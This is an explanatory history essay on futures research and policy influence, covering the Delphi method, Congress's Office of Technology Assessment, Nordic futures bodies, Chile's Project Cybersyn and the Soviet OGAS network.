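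The report's forecasts were fairly good, but it had no clear effect on policy. Its main recommendation was a permanent federal board to watch for new inventions and coordinate the existing planning boards in 47 states and 1,100 cities. Roosevelt did set up a National Resources Planning Board in 1939, but he had wanted a permanent planning agency for years, and this one worked mainly on public works and postwar social policy. Congress abolished it in 1943.

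### How a Delphi panel worked

After the war, much American futures research took place at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked mainly for the Air Force. Its staff often needed answers that nobody could calculate, so they asked experts. But when experts met in committees, whoever talked most tended to sway the group, whether or not that person knew most. To avoid this, RAND developed the Delphi method, which keeps the experts apart.

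Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used it to look up to fifty years ahead. Six panels answered four questionnaires each, about two months apart. Of the 82 people who took part, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The panel on scientific breakthroughs went through these steps:

1. Each expert privately listed inventions that the world urgently needed and could have within 50 years. The organisers merged the lists into 49 items, including reliable weather forecasts.
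2. Each expert estimated how likely every item was to arrive in each of several periods. From this the organisers worked out the year by which that expert gave the item an even chance. For weather forecasts the median, or middle answer, was 1975. A quarter of the panel put it before 1972 and a quarter after 1988.
3. The organisers sent back a summary. On the ten items where the panel roughly agreed, including the weather, they asked anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. On 17 disputed items they asked for a new estimate, and for reasons from anyone whose date was unusually early or late.
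4. They dropped or reworded some items, reported the state of opinion again, and asked for a last revision.

Estimates usually moved closer together. For the widespread use of drugs to control personality, the median shifted from 2050 to 2000 in a single round. But Gordon and Helmer had reworded that question, so they could not tell how many experts had changed their minds.

Agreement is also different from accuracy. In a paper for an Air Force symposium, RAND's Norman Dalkey described tests using almanac-style questions with known answers (Dalkey (1967), in *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*). In one test, people who reconsidered their answers without seeing anyone else's ended up about as accurate as those who received feedback. In another, ten graduate students did slightly better by questionnaire than in structured discussion, but their second-round answers were more accurate than their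 fourth.

Dalkey knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used Delphi to support a specific policy decision. Governments later adopted the method. Japan's government has run a national Delphi survey of science and technology about every five years since 1971. This is a lasting change in how officials gather opinion, but it doesn't show what they do with the results.

### Toffler's admirers in Congress

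Alvin Toffler, an American journalist, wanted ordinary citizens as well as panels of experts to think about the future. In his 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*, he argued that change was coming faster than people could absorb it, and that elected legislatures, which he considered a technology of the industrial age, were overwhelmed by decisions. His remedy was "anticipatory democracy", in which citizens would meet to work out long-range goals for their community and politicians would legislate with those goals in view. Public television in Boston broadcast a three-day Town Meeting of the Future, according to the blog Kowincidence (2009).

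Congress adopted the forecasting more readily than the public meetings. In 1974 the House added a "foresight provision" to its rules, directing committees to "undertake futures research and forecasting" on matters within their jurisdiction. The journalist William Lanouette described the results in *National Journal* in 1978. The Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, had opened a Futures Research Group whose five analysts were getting requests from more than half of congressional offices. Seventy members belonged to a Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, which met monthly for a buffet and a talk by a guest such as Toffler, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, or Herman Kahn, who had published a book of forecasts for the year 2000 with Anthony Wiener.

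Little of this became law. The Futures Research Group wrote its first "impact forecast" in 1977, for a committee report on a bill about generating electricity alongside industrial steam. One participant told Lanouette that it would be a great achievement if members just learned that some problems had no legislative solution.

Futurists probably did bring about the foresight provision, because hardly anyone else was asking for such a rule. It was still in force in 2016, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Reflections on Federal Foresight Initiatives in the 1970s* (2016), a memoir by an official who had worked on these measures. But a committee can ignore the rule and still send its bill to the floor.

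Toffler's own network of supporters "died on the vine", as Kowincidence's *1976* (2009) puts it. The Reagan administration abolished the planning staffs of civilian departments in 1981. It also rejected *Global 2000*, a long study of population and natural resources that President Carter had commissioned.

### An answer to "faceless technocrats"

The memoir also counts the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) among the futurists' achievements. Congress had wanted something like it for a decade. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged to Congress. Committees had to rely on testimony from the scientists who would spend the money. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* recounts how disputes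 over a supersonic airliner and an anti-missile system then made members more suspicious of what the executive branch told them.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972. Within two years it had also founded the Congressional Budget Office, and it was expanding its other research staffs to hold its own against President Nixon. It would probably have set up an office like OTA without futurists. Futurists have a stronger claim to having shaped part of its design. According to the National Academy of Public Administration memoir, leading futurists worked on the design directly, and the law spelled out how to carry out an assessment. OTA was close to the opposite of a technocracy, since its purpose was to help elected politicians question experts.

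A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and appointed its director. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study. The staff then assembled a panel of experts and interest groups who disagreed with one another, hired outside specialists, and sent drafts out for review. The report set out several options with the arguments for each but did not recommend one. A study could take 18 months or more. OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $21 million in 1995. From 1985 Congress capped its staff at 143, not counting contractors. The office produced about 750 reports and papers.

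Members of both parties distrusted the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) at first. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the agency over. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) credits John Gibbons, director from 1979, with repairing OTA's reputation by keeping out of party fights. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Gibbons had the paper reviewed by three outside experts, who told him to keep it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

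### Did OTA's reports change bills?

Some did, though OTA's admirers claimed more than they could show. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a tribute by a Republican who had sat on OTA's board, lists the Energy Security Act of 1980, the Clean Air Act and the Superfund law on toxic waste, but says only that OTA "took part in high-profile debates" on them. It also credits OTA's studies with making clear that the end of communist central planning was inevitable. Vary Coates, who had worked at OTA, was more modest, writing in The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* that a report "occasionally" had a clear and identifiable impact.

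Medicare's coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine is one of the better examples of influence by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, did not pay for preventive care in the 1970s. In 1979 OTA calculated that vaccinating older people against pneumococcal pneumonia would add years of healthy life at low cost. Congress made an exception for that vaccine in 1980. The timing and the exact match with what OTA had studied suggest that its work influenced Congress, although doctors and the manufacturer had their own reasons to want the exception.

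The evidence that OTA influenced policy is weaker for lie detectors. OTA reported in 1983 that there was little scientific support for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. Unions had campaigned against the tests for years, so OTA probably gave them a better argument for a ban they already wanted.

Counting statutes may miss much of OTA's influence. Houghton noted that one study of climate change helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. Most bills fail, and a member who dropped a bad idea after reading an OTA report would leave no record of it.

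### Gingrich closes the office

Newt Gingrich, the Republican who became Speaker of the House in January 1995, was a friend of Toffler's. They met in the 1970s, when Gingrich was teaching history at a college in Georgia, and Gingrich took part in the Clearinghouse on the Future after he entered Congress in 1979. When his party won the House in November 1994, he told its members to read Toffler's *The Third Wave*. He also wrote the foreword to a book by Toffler and his wife, Heidi. Toffler had signed the "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age", a manifesto about the internet, in 1994. Within months of the election, Gingrich's majority ended both the Clearinghouse and OTA.

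Republicans had promised to cut Congress's own spending. In March 1995 Senator Connie Mack, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, said he would end its funding (AIP's FYI, *On the Edge*, 1995). His House counterpart, Ron Packard, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do its work. Houghton tried to save most of OTA by moving it into the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer staff and a budget of $15 million. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the House adopted this plan. The committee rejected it because it thought the merger would harm the Research Service. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

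The promise to save money does not explain why Republicans chose to cut this agency, because its $22 million budget made no difference to the federal deficit. Many of them thought it was biased, and they remembered the missile paper. io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science* quotes Gingrich's 2001 explanation: "We constantly found scientists who thought what they were saying was not correct."

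The Federation of American Scientists argues instead that OTA closed because too few members had ever used it. The rules for requesting a study support this view, since a House Republican who wanted one had to ask through a Democratic chair. Democrats had controlled the House for forty years, so no Republican there had chaired a committee. The Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, had many more users to defend them. OTA's neutrality didn't help either, because its reports made no recommendations and so gave neither side a victory to thank it for. Bias and lack of demand probably worked together, because members who had never commissioned a report knew OTA mainly from the ones that annoyed their party.

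There is no sign that Toffler had any part in the decision. His friendship with Gingrich shows that a politician's reading list is not reliable evidence of policy.

### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed OTA's founding law, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. Rush Holt, a physicist who represented New Jersey, tried for years to revive the office, without success. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for OTA, but the final budget left the money out. A study that Congress ordered at about the same time did not assess revival as an option. One of its authors pointed out that Congress had for 25 years chosen not to revive the office.

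Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), do much of the work that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) used to do. They began with a 2002 pilot study on using biometrics, such as fingerprints, at the border. By April 2020 they had published 16 technology assessments, whereas OTA had put out up to 55 reports of various kinds in a year. GAO opened a larger science and technology team in 2019, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. The agency as a whole has since been shrinking, and in its 2027 budget request it expected to have about 10 per cent fewer staff than at the end of the 2024 financial year.

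In October 2026, four Democrats and a Republican introduced a bill for a new Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint that the Office of Technology Assessment was too slow. The bill specifies no funding, and its sponsors had about two months to pass it before the session ended.

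### Finland and Sweden

OTA had more lasting success abroad. Houghton listed seven European countries and the European Community as having copied or adapted it by 1995. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology and the German parliament's technology assessment office both still operate. Finland and Sweden went further and set up official bodies to study the future in general.

Sweden started first, with a working party led by Alva Myrdal, a government minister, that reported in 1972. Myrdal worried that armies and large companies would dominate futures research, and wanted it to serve democratic debate. The next year Prime Minister Olof Palme's government opened a Secretariat for Futures Studies, attached to his office.

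The Secretariat's best-known study, from 1978, compared a future Sweden powered by nuclear reactors with one that ran on sun, wind and plant fuels. In 1980, after a referendum, the Swedish parliament voted to close every reactor by 2010. Sweden missed that deadline and still runs six reactors. The study gave opponents of nuclear power a worked-out alternative, but Sweden would very probably have held the referendum without it. An anti-nuclear prime minister had taken office in 1976, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania persuaded the Social Democrats to accept a referendum.

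Sweden moved the Secretariat from the centre of government to a research council in 1980, and in 1987 it became an independent research institute, which still exists. Finland's Committee for the Future is still part of parliament, which set it up in 1993, during a severe recession that followed the loss of trade with the Soviet Union, and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary MPs from across the parties, so a change of government does not put it under the other side's control, as a change of prime minister could with the Secretariat in Sweden.

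The Finnish committee is secure but has little power. It rarely handles bills and has no money to allocate, so its studies of technology and society inform other committees, which make the decisions. It has the most influence over the government through a report on Finland's long-term future, which ministers must present once in each four-year parliament and to which the committee drafts parliament's reply.

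## What did Project Cybersyn do in Chile?

Project Cybersyn was an attempt to manage Chile's nationalised industries with telex machines, one computer and a theory of organisation modelled on the human nervous system. Salvador Allende's socialist government began it in November 1971, and the army ended it in September 1973. It gave officials faster news from the factories, and its telex machines helped them direct scarce supplies during a strike in October 1972. But it was never used to plan production, and the futuristic control room that made it famous was hardly used. Much of what historians know comes from Eden Medina, who interviewed many participants for *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) and *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

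### Why Allende's government hired a management consultant

Allende won the presidency in 1970 with just over 36 per cent of the vote and promised to take over the main industries by legal means. His ministries had a list of companies to nationalise, but workers did not wait for it. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) recounts that workers at the Yarur textile mill went on strike in April 1971 to make the government take over their factory. According to Medina, fewer than a quarter of the firms the state took over in Allende's first year were on the original list. By the end of 1971, the state had acquired the largest mines and 68 other private companies.

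The government sent in its own managers, known as interventors. It divided these jobs among the parties in its coalition, whether or not a party had enough qualified people. Some interventors were capable, but others were incompetent or corrupt, and workers sometimes refused to listen to a manager from a rival party. Ministers also knew little about what the factories were producing, because economic statistics took about six months to reach them.

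The state development corporation, CORFO, had to sort this out. Its third-ranking official was Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer. As a student he had worked for a consultancy run by Stafford Beer, a British former steel manager who applied cybernetics to companies. He had also read Beer's books. Flores wrote to Beer for advice in July 1971, and Beer offered to do the work himself. He charged $500 a day plus a supply of chocolate, wine and cigars, according to Americas Quarterly's *Allende's Strange Plan to Connect Chile, Long Before the Internet*.

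Beer first arrived in Santiago on 4 November 1971. Americas Quarterly dates his arrival to November 1972, which must be a mistake, because the same article describes officials using his telex network in October 1972. The project's computer had also produced its first results that March.

Flores paid for the project from CORFO's budget and later told Medina that he hadn't needed to convince anyone. Beer still wanted President Allende's support and explained the plan to him on 12 November. Allende had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. He asked for a system that would decentralise, involve workers and reduce bureaucracy. When Beer reached the top level of his diagram, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, the people." This account comes from Beer, though Medina notes that his interpreter confirmed it.

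Cybersyn is a much clearer example of influence on policy than anything the Technocracy movement achieved in the New Deal. A Chilean government with so many new factories would have looked for a way to monitor them, but it would hardly have chosen this one if Flores had not read Beer.

### The Viable System Model

Beer thought that any organisation able to survive, from a living cell to a country, needs the same five functions. He called this the Viable System Model and numbered the functions from the bottom up. In a state textile company with three mills, for example, System 1 would be the mills, which make the cloth and solve most of their own problems. System 2 passes information between the mills and up to head office, so that two mills don't both count on the same delivery of cotton. System 3 is the operations director, who runs the company from day to day. System 4 studies new products,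 machinery and future demand, a job that almost no Chilean company assigned to anyone. System 5 is the chief executive, who sets the general direction.

The same pattern repeats at every level. The textile company is one of several operating units under a textile committee, the committee is a unit of CORFO, and CORFO is a unit of the government.

Beer took his argument for leaving most decisions to the mills from Ross Ashby, another British cybernetician. According to Ashby's "law of requisite variety", a controller needs a range of responses as wide as the range of problems it has to deal with. If 100 factories can each go wrong in 20 ways, there are 2,000 possible faults, and a minister with a few dozen standard orders cannot deal with them all. Beer wanted factories to correct their own faults and call on their superiors only when they couldn't, whereas Soviet cyberneticians mostly hoped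 that computers would produce a better central plan.

Senior managers could still overrule everyone else. Beer accepted that one division's needs might have to give way to another's, and that only senior managers could settle such conflicts. A factory's freedom therefore depended on how long those managers would wait before stepping in.

### Telex machines, software, a simulator and a room

Cybersyn's telex network, called Cybernet, connected the factories to Santiago. A telex machine is a typewriter that sends text over telephone lines to a similar machine. The previous government had bought 400 of them and left them in storage, which helped because Chile was short of foreign currency and the United States was cutting off its credit. Beer described the system as working in real time, though each firm reported only once a day. Team members sometimes won over factory managers by offering a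 free telex, and some private owners asked to join so they could have one too.

The Cyberstride software checked the factories' figures for signs of trouble. A team at the consulting firm Arthur Andersen in London wrote a temporary version while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one. The state computer company could spare only one mainframe. The team began on the company's best IBM machine but moved to a less busy Burroughs computer after delays passed 48 hours.

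CHECO, short for "Chilean economy", was a simulator in which officials could try out policies before adopting them. Ron Anderton, a British engineer, led most of the work in England. The first tests gave disappointing results, which Beer's team blamed on out-of-date national statistics. CHECO remained an experiment. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), found no sign in Medina's book that any decision-maker had consulted it.

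The operations room was a hexagon with seven fibreglass chairs, each with buttons in the armrest for changing the displays. Slide projectors behind the walls produced the displays, which looked like computer screens, and graphic designers drew the charts by hand. Beer left out keyboards because he assumed the men in the chairs could not type, and he didn't want a female typist between them and the machinery. He also thought large buttons would suit committees of workers. Allende tried a chair in December 1972, but the room remained a prototype.

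### From a day's output to an alert

Engineers visited each factory and chose about five things to measure, such as output, raw materials used and absenteeism. Beer wanted three values for each measure. The actual value was what the factory achieved that day. Its capability was what it could achieve with its existing machines, workers and supplies if everything went well, and its potential was what it could achieve after investment and the removal of obstacles.

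Suppose a mill weaves 60 rolls of cloth a day, could weave 80 as it stands, and could weave 100 with new looms. Beer's three ratios would be:

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity | actual ÷ capability = 60 ÷ 80 | 0.75 |
| Latency | capability ÷ potential = 80 ÷ 100 | 0.80 |
| Performance | actual ÷ potential = 60 ÷ 100 | 0.60 |

Performance is also productivity multiplied by latency (0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60), so the ratios separate two reasons for a poor result. This mill should first find out why it is weaving 20 rolls fewer than it could. Another mill might also weave 60 rolls and have a potential of 100, but already be weaving as much as its present looms allow. Its performance would also be 0.60, but its productivity would be 1.00 and its latency 0.60. That mill would need new looms, because stricter management would not raise its output.

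The ratios have no units, so officials could compare cloth with cement. But capability and potential are estimates. If the first mill's manager persuaded the engineers that it could weave only 65 rolls, its productivity would rise from 0.75 to 0.92 without it weaving any more cloth. Shalizi notes that Medina never mentions the risk of managers adjusting their figures, and suggests that the risk would have mattered if Cybersyn had become important.

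Now suppose that the mill's productivity has been about 0.90 for weeks and drops to 0.75 on a Monday. Under Beer's design, this would happen next:

1. The mill sends its figures to Santiago by telex, and staff there enter them into the computer.
2. Cyberstride compares the new ratio with earlier ones. It estimates whether the drop is ordinary variation, a brief accident, a lasting fall or the start of a decline. A single low reading could be any of these, but another on Tuesday would make a brief accident less likely.
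3. If the change looks serious, the mill's interventor receives an alert, and nobody else does. Beer called it an "algedonic" signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.
4. The interventor has a fixed time, say four days, to deal with the problem in whatever way seems best. If productivity recovers, the matter ends there.
5. If it does not, the alert goes up to CORFO's textile committee. Should the committee fail too, CORFO's general managers take over, and they can bring the hardest cases to senior officials in the operations room.

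Beer called the choice of these time limits "designing freedom", but the staff did not follow the procedure. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent each day's results straight to CORFO without notifying the interventors. According to Medina's book, as Shalizi quotes it, the staff alerted the factory, CORFO's telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, at the same time. The accounts differ on whether the factory was told, but in both, it had no time to act before CORFO knew.

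The computer was also too slow for the job. Shalizi concludes that the delay between measurement and result made Cyberstride a "complete flop" at catching problems early. Busy managers therefore had little reason to send in their figures, and Benadof's team struggled to get them to do so daily.

### How far the project got

By May 1973 Cybersyn included 26.7 per cent of the nationalised firms, and these firms brought in half of the sector's revenue. Medina took these figures from Allende's annual message to Congress, where Allende had every reason to present the project well. The figures include firms that had joined "to some degree", so a factory could be counted even if its manager ignored the results. Still, connecting more than 100 firms in about eighteen months was fast, and starting with large ones made sense.

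The project did improve the government's information. After the strike of October 1972, CORFO used the telex network to compile a daily report on production, transport and bottlenecks, which was delivered by hand to the presidential palace. Its figures were a few days old instead of six months old. CORFO also set up a directorate to connect more firms to the network and make more use of the data.

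Cybersyn did much less for workers. Beer told the engineers to build their factory models with workers' committees, but many of them talked only to managers or condescended to workers. Most workers never knew the system existed. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories for the project, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met a single manager who cared about the project's central idea. He feared that the project might add to the bureaucracy. The case of Mademsa, which made electrical equipment, was more hopeful. Employees there used the production figures to argue for bonuses, but the company dropped Cybersyn when its interventor left.

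This result fits Peter Hall's distinction between goals and instruments. CORFO gained a new instrument for monitoring factories, but the relationship between managers and workers, which Beer and Allende had wanted to transform, changed little.

Beer responded by becoming more ambitious. He had already proposed giving households a small dial for showing approval or disapproval of politicians speaking on television, and his son built some prototypes. By the end of 1972 he wanted to extend cybernetics from production to distribution and consumption. Espejo and many of the engineers preferred to concentrate on practical tools for managing the economy.

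The press described Cybersyn as far more powerful than it was. In January 1973 the *Observer* in London ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer", and the Chilean magazine *Qué Pasa* warned that the government was using a secret plan to control people. Brazil's military government and South Africa's apartheid government invited Beer to build similar systems, which dismayed him.

### The truck owners' strike

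In October 1972 about 40,000 truck owners stopped work to resist plans for a state trucking company. Shopkeepers, doctors and other professionals joined them, and the United States gave the strikers substantial financial support. Chile is more than 4,000 kilometres long, and without trucks its factories would soon run out of materials and its shops out of food.

Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and others for transport, industry, energy, banking, farming, health and supplies. Officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open, where the government's trucks were and what each region lacked. Beer estimated that they sent 2,000 messages a day. Members of the project and officials from outside it told Medina that the network had helped the government survive until the strike ended on 2 November.

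Gustavo Silva, who was responsible for energy at CORFO, told Medina in 2003, almost 31 years later, that the telex network had helped officials coordinate 200 trucks to counter the effects of the strike. The best-known claim exaggerates his account by saying that the telex machines let 200 loyal trucks make up for the 40,000 on strike. Even if every striking owner had only one truck, 200 would be half of one per cent of 40,000, so each loyal truck would have had to do the work of 200. The loyal trucks could have carried fuel to a hospital or a critical part to a refinery, but they couldn't have supplied the country.

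Industry held up better than those numbers suggest. The economist Sebastian Edwards, in *Networked Information and Industrial Output* (2026), estimates that the strike cut industrial output by about 9 per cent. He modelled how badly it should have hurt each of twenty sectors, given how much they depended on trucking. The four sectors that the government had designated as priorities beat the model's predictions by an average of 17 index points. Edwards found that if the priority labels were random, a gap as large as the one between priority and other sectors would appear about one time in ten, which is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard of one in twenty.

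The priority sectors that did well also tended to have state-owned firms, simple supply chains and help from the army with distribution, so Edwards's comparison cannot isolate the effect of the telex machines. In food and drink, where coordination mattered most, priority status gave no measurable protection. Workers' efforts may also explain some of the resilience. According to an article in *Chile: the balanced view*, a collection about the Allende years, industry suffered less than farming because workers tried to keep the factories running against their managers' wishes.

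Shalizi argues that only the telex machines mattered in the strike and that cybernetics contributed nothing. Officials read messages and sent out orders, without using Cyberstride, the simulator or the unfinished operations room. Shalizi thinks telegrams would have worked as well. He credits the telex with buying Allende time and a stronger bargaining position, but not with defeating the strike, which ended when Allende brought senior officers into his cabinet and made concessions to the conservatives.

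Flores's specialised centres, each handling its own field and reporting to a hub, resemble Beer's Viable System Model. An admirer of Beer could credit cybernetics for them, since it is a theory of organisation and doesn't require a computer. But Flores could have come up with the same arrangement without any theory. Governments had run emergencies from command centres long before Beer, who took the idea for his operations room from Britain's in the Second World War.

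Shalizi is probably right about how officials used the network, but Beer's theory was part of the reason it existed. The telex machines had stayed in storage since the 1960s until a project inspired by cybernetics installed them in factories. The government had set up the network for reasons unrelated to strikes, and it was already working when the crisis came.

Flores believed Allende made him economy minister because of his work during the strike. In that job he came to doubt that Cybersyn could do much about inflation, the black market or the threat of a coup. When truck owners stopped work again in August 1973, officials used the telex network as before. It could not protect drivers from attack, and by the middle of the month 20 people had died.

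### What survived the coup

On 8 September 1973, Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace. The armed forces overthrew him three days later, and he died in the palace. That day, Espejo and a colleague left CORFO's headquarters with four packages of project documents. Army officers questioned team members and tried to understand the system. They then lost interest and dismantled the room, and one soldier stabbed the slides with a knife.

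No part of Cybersyn lasted as a Chilean institution. By 1975 the military government had adopted the programme of the "Chicago Boys", free-market economists who wanted to sell most of the nationalised firms. Hall calls this kind of change in goals third-order, and it left no place for a system that helped the state run factories. Flores spent three years in prison, then moved to California and later became a Chilean senator. In the 1980s Beer worked with Víctor Ganón on an information system for the government of Uruguay. *After Chile* (Wood, 2026) presents that system as a second chance for the ideas behind Cybersyn.

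Project Cybersyn has been more influential as an example than it was as a tool of government. *The Cybersystemic Praxis Demands Governance Innovations* (Espejo, 2015) presents it as a vision of how citizens and policymakers could govern together. Drew Frayne, writing for Ireland's Socialist Party, calls it a vital part of Allende's attempt to free Chile from international capitalism and the market. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012), describes it as a way for "powerful men" to run the economy. The socialist magazine Jacobin is also critical, calling the project "a masterful branding effort" by a small faction in the government. Beer did take publicity seriously, and had the well-known folk singer Ángel Parra write a song about the computer.

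Cybersyn is poor evidence for or against economic planning because it did not plan. Shalizi compares it to a modern management dashboard, which displays indicators and gives a warning when one changes. If a mill ran short of cotton, an alert could tell officials, but they would still have to decide which other mill should go without. The Technocrats' energy prices had left the same kind of choice unsettled. Chile's shortages and inflation therefore do not settle whether computers can plan an economy, and neither do a few weeks of directing trucks by telex.

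## Where else did cybernetic planning reach the state?

Cybernetic planners got the leaders of the Soviet Union and China to listen to them, and in the United States analysts with a related method took charge of the defence budget. Soviet ministries installed computers but never built the national network meant to connect them. China's leaders adopted a one-child limit in 1980 after a missile scientist showed them his projections, though scholars disagree about whether he changed their minds. The Pentagon kept its new budgeting system for decades, while the rest of the American government dropped it within six years.

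### Glushkov's network

By 1960 about three million Soviet officials were trying to keep track of the planned economy. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) cites a forecast that within twenty years, meeting growth targets would require a bureaucracy as large as the whole working population. Computers offered an alternative, and by then it was safe to recommend them. The historian Slava Gerovitch recounts in Nautilus that the Soviet press had denounced cybernetics as a pseudo-science in the early 1950s, but the Communist Party's 1961 programme called it crucial to building communism.

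Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialised in military computing, was the first person to propose a national computer network. In 1959 he suggested that the armed forces build computer centres that would handle economic problems in peacetime and military ones in war. The military refused to mix the two, according to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. Kitov had also criticised the Defence Ministry's record on computers, and he lost his post and his party membership.

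Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea in 1962 at the request of Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy premier. In 1963 Glushkov visited at least a hundred factories, mines and farms to see how information moved between them. His plan, later called the All-State Automated System or OGAS, had three levels. About 20,000 local centres would collect data from factories and offices, 100 to 200 larger centres would serve the main cities, and a centre in Moscow would oversee the whole network.

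Unlike Cybersyn, OGAS was meant to plan the economy. Suppose a tractor factory ran short of steel. Under the existing system, its manager would write to his ministry, which would write to the ministry for steel, and both would wait for the next revision of the plan. With OGAS, the shortage would appear in a shared data bank that authorised officials could consult from any point on the network. Computers would work out which mill had steel to spare and how the change affected everyone else. The state would still decide who got what. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* explains that Glushkov wanted computer modelling to make planning faster, without replacing plans with market prices.

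Glushkov also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments. The president of the Academy of Sciences warned him that this would only cause controversy, so he took it out of the main plan. He wrote to the party's Central Committee about it separately, but without result.

The network would have cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years. Glushkov expected it to bring in at least 100 billion, but he told Kosygin that it was more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined. A group of economists proposed instead to give factories more freedom and judge them partly by profit, which they said would cost no more than the paper for the decree. Kosygin became premier in 1964 and introduced a version of their reform the following year.

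### The Politburo meets without Brezhnev

Glushkov's plan then spent several years with agencies that had reasons to dislike it. The government gave it first to the Central Statistical Administration, whose head argued that Lenin had founded his agency and that it was managing well. A commission rejected the agency's version in 1966, and the state planning agency, Gosplan, took over. By 1968 Gosplan had produced no design for the network. It proposed instead that each ministry build its own system and that the government connect them later.

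News of ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet later developed, revived the project. Soviet leaders set up a new commission with Glushkov as deputy chairman. He wanted a powerful state committee to run OGAS and reform government administration. The Politburo, the party's ruling body, met in Stalin's old office in the Kremlin to decide. Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) dates the meeting to 1 October 1970. Bodrova and Kalinov's *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation*, which draws on declassified party archives, dates the decision to 30 September.

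The two most powerful men in the country missed the meeting. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, was in Baku for an anniversary, and Kosygin was at the funeral of Egypt's president. By Glushkov's account, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer played music whenever a hen laid an egg. He said the country should automate all its poultry farms before considering anything as foolish as a national system.

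Garbuzov's opposition went beyond the joke. Glushkov learned two years later that Garbuzov had warned Kosygin, the premier who had first asked for OGAS, that the party would use the new committee to check up on Kosygin's own economic decisions.

The Politburo adopted a weaker proposal. It created a department for computing inside the existing State Committee for Science and Technology, plus a research institute on management, and a decree of 8 October put this into effect. Accounts differ on what it dropped. Glushkov said it kept the network of computing centres and removed the economic models, while Reynolds says it allowed the computers but not the links between them. Glushkov was in the room, so his account of the decision is probably more accurate. In practice the country got neither the models nor a working national network. Peters describes the outcome as "neither fully rejected nor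 approved", a phrase quoted in Yee's 2017 review of *How Not to Network a Nation*.

### Six hundred systems that could not talk to each other

The Soviet Union did computerise many factories. Glushkov's institute installed a management system at a television factory in Lviv in the mid-1960s and then designed a standard version for a radio plant at Kuntsevo in Moscow. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which he dictated shortly before his death in 1982, he says he obtained orders requiring nine ministries to base 600 systems on the Kuntsevo design. Most of the ministries put "Kuntsevo" on their paperwork and kept their own designs. Only the Ministry of Machine Building, which had started late and had little existing work to protect, really followed the standard.

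Gerovitch thinks the ministries' behaviour explains the failure of the whole programme. He compares them to fiefdoms that did not want to share information or decisions. Each built a computer system incompatible with the others, and officials used the new machines to protect their positions. According to his figures, the number of documents circulating in the economy each year rose from about 4 billion in the early 1970s to about 800 billion in the mid-1980s. Computers cannot have caused all that increase, but they did not reduce the paperwork.

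Peters also blames the administrators. Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016) quotes him on the "entrenched bureaucratic corruption and conflicts of interest at the heart of the system". He argues that Soviet officials competed like firms in an unregulated market, while the Americans who built ARPANET cooperated with the help of public money. Factory managers also had reason to resist, because they often survived by hiding spare materials and misreporting output. The CIA observed in an assessment of Soviet factory computing that tightly integrated systems left "little room for error or obfuscation".

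Yee finds this only partly convincing. He points out that OGAS was a huge project tied to rebuilding an entire economy, whereas ARPANET in its early years had no specific goals and relied heavily on graduate students. The United States also had far more computers, with over 40,000 in 1967 compared with 1,470 in use in the Soviet Union, according to Bodrova and Kalinov. Even a loyal and honest bureaucracy would have struggled to connect 20,000 centres. But the shortage of machines does not explain why ministries that had computers made them incompatible, and Peters and Gerovitch explain that better.

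Glushkov therefore had little effect on policy. His proposal probably led to the new department and institute. He had less influence on the factory systems, because the government had already planned 574 automated systems of various kinds in 1967, and every industrial country was buying computers for its factories. He failed to get the network, which was his distinctive contribution.

His plans did alarm Washington. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that its commitment to cybernetics would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage", and the administration set up a panel of experts to study the threat.

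### Song Jian's equations

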